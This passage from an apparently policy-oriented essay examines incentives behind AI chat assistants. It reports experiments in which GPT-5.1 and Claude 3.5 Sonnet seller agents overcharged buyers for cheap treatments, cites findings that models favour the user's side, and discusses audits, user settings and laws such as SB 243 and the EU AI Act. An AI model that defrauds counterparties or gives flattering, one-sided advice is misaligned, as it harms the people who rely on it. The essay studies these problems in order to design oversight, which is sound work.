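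Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had copies of GPT-5.1 play buyers and sellers, and varied the objective in the sellers' instructions. With no rule, the seller can give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Under verifiability, the seller must charge for the treatment given. Under liability, the seller must solve the buyer's problem but may still overcharge. The table covers single-round markets.

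| Seller's assigned objective | Does the seller cheat? | Buyers who enter: no rule | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Maximise its own payoff | Yes | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fairness between buyer and seller | Rarely | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Maximise the joint payoff | Rarely | Almost 100% | 100% | 100% |

The assigned objective affected fraud far more than the rules did. With no rule, sellers that had no objective behaved like those told to maximise their own payoff, and always planned to charge the expensive price for the cheap treatment. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* found much the same with an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human sellers in that study were more honest, overcharging in only 15 to 20 per cent of their decisions.

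Verifiability did little good, which matters here because chat users can already see every message they receive. Sellers with no assigned objective kept cheating over 16 rounds. When buyers could not recognise individual sellers, each market earned a total of $234 with no rule and $129 under verifiability.

Reputation did not reliably help buyers. When sellers maximised their own payoff, buyers as a group earned $55 if they could recognise sellers and $160 if they could not. They would have earned about $102 by staying out of the market. When sellers had no objective, recognising them raised buyers' earnings from $103 to $184. Erlei and Meub found that buyers looked mainly for low prices and paid little attention to the incentives those prices gave sellers. A person who asks an AI agent to choose an adviser may therefore get little protection.

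Over repeated rounds, sellers told to care about fairness gave many buyers the expensive treatment for a small problem, apparently to even out the two sides' earnings. Sellers told to maximise the joint payoff served buyers best but lost $60 as a group, which no company could sustain for long.

Liability brought every buyer into the market because it guaranteed a solution. Sellers could still overcharge or sell more treatment than necessary. For chat assistants, a duty to compensate users for failed projects might discourage careless praise, but it could also lead companies to advise against everything uncertain.

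Disclosing the seller's objective to buyers was more promising. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, human sellers could hand their decisions to a language model and choose its objective. When buyers could see the objective, sellers whose models maximised the joint payoff attracted most of the business, and the market did better than one with only human sellers. This gain disappeared when the objective was hidden. A chat company could similarly publish what its reward signals favour. However, buyers in the experiment knew that the disclosure was true, while chat users would need someone to check it.

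All these results come from a stylised game. The instructions to act as participants and find a strategy may have encouraged the models to treat fraud as a legitimate move. A model with ordinary chat instructions might behave better when a real person asks for advice.

### Separating advice from sales

A company that sells ads can keep advertisers' names and bids out of the text its assistant reads. To remove its own interest in longer conversations, it would also have to keep ad revenue out of the reward signal and launch decisions. An outside auditor could check the reward signal from training records. Launch decisions are harder to check because the executives who make them will usually know how much the ads earn.

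A company could also separate the work between models. One model, trained only to forecast accurately, could judge a plan before another offers to write the letter to investors. Users who don't want a verdict might skip the first model, so the company would have to decide whether to show them the forecast anyway.

Users can easily get a second opinion from a rival's model, but it may share the first one's faults. If two assistants each miss a plan's fatal flaw 40 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it in 16 per cent of cases. If they always miss the same flaws, both miss it in 40 per cent of cases and asking the second adds nothing. The real figure is probably somewhere between the two, since every model that Conlon and Schwardmann tested favoured the user's side. Users can improve their chances of catching the flaw by presenting the plan as a stranger's and leaving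 out the first assistant's verdict.

### What users can control

A company could give users a switch that turns off closing offers and suggested next steps. The switch would have to work better than a typed request, since the teacher who repeatedly told ChatGPT to leave out suggestions kept getting them. The company can test it by counting how many replies still end with an offer. It should also check whether offers have moved to the middle of the reply.

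Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT users can choose a personality, including "candid" and "friendly". A candid setting helps people who want criticism, but someone attached to a weak idea may well choose the friendly one. A sensible design would let users change the assistant's tone without changing its estimate of a plan's chance of success. Testers can check this by asking each personality about the same plan and comparing the estimates.

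Some of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed recognised that they were becoming dependent on chatbots or getting one-sided validation, but continued anyway. The researchers conclude that responsibility should lie with the design and the incentives behind it. Settings that users have to find and switch on leave most of that responsibility with them.

### Outside access and the law

Outsiders could judge many of these measures if they could see the results of companies' A/B tests. The most useful records would cover every test that changed the assistant's replies, including rejected versions, and report the effects on message counts, return rates and how often the assistant endorsed weak ideas. Otherwise, a company could publish only the tests that made it look good. If companies registered each test in advance, along with the main outcomes it would measure, omissions would be visible.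 An auditor could work with totals without reading anyone's conversations.

Regulators have some powers of this kind, but few that apply to ordinary advice. Velasco and colleagues point to Article 74(13) of the European Union's AI Act, which can give authorities access to the source code of high-risk systems when documents and other tests are insufficient. The Act's high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and would not normally include a general assistant that comments on a business plan.

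American law has focused on companion chatbots, children and people in crisis. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, with exceptions for those used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if users could reasonably mistake it for a person. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue.

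An early version of California's bill would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and against encouraging greater use, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. A company could therefore fully comply with the law even if its assistant ended every reply to an adult with a teaser.

A ban in the AI Act comes closer to the informed-user benchmark. Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited AI systems from using manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if they then make a decision they would not otherwise have made and significant harm is likely. Losing twenty minutes to a teaser would be unlikely to count as significant harm. A regulator might have a case if people had spent their savings on plans that an assistant praised, but it would have to show that the praise was a manipulative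 or deceptive technique rather than a bad forecast.
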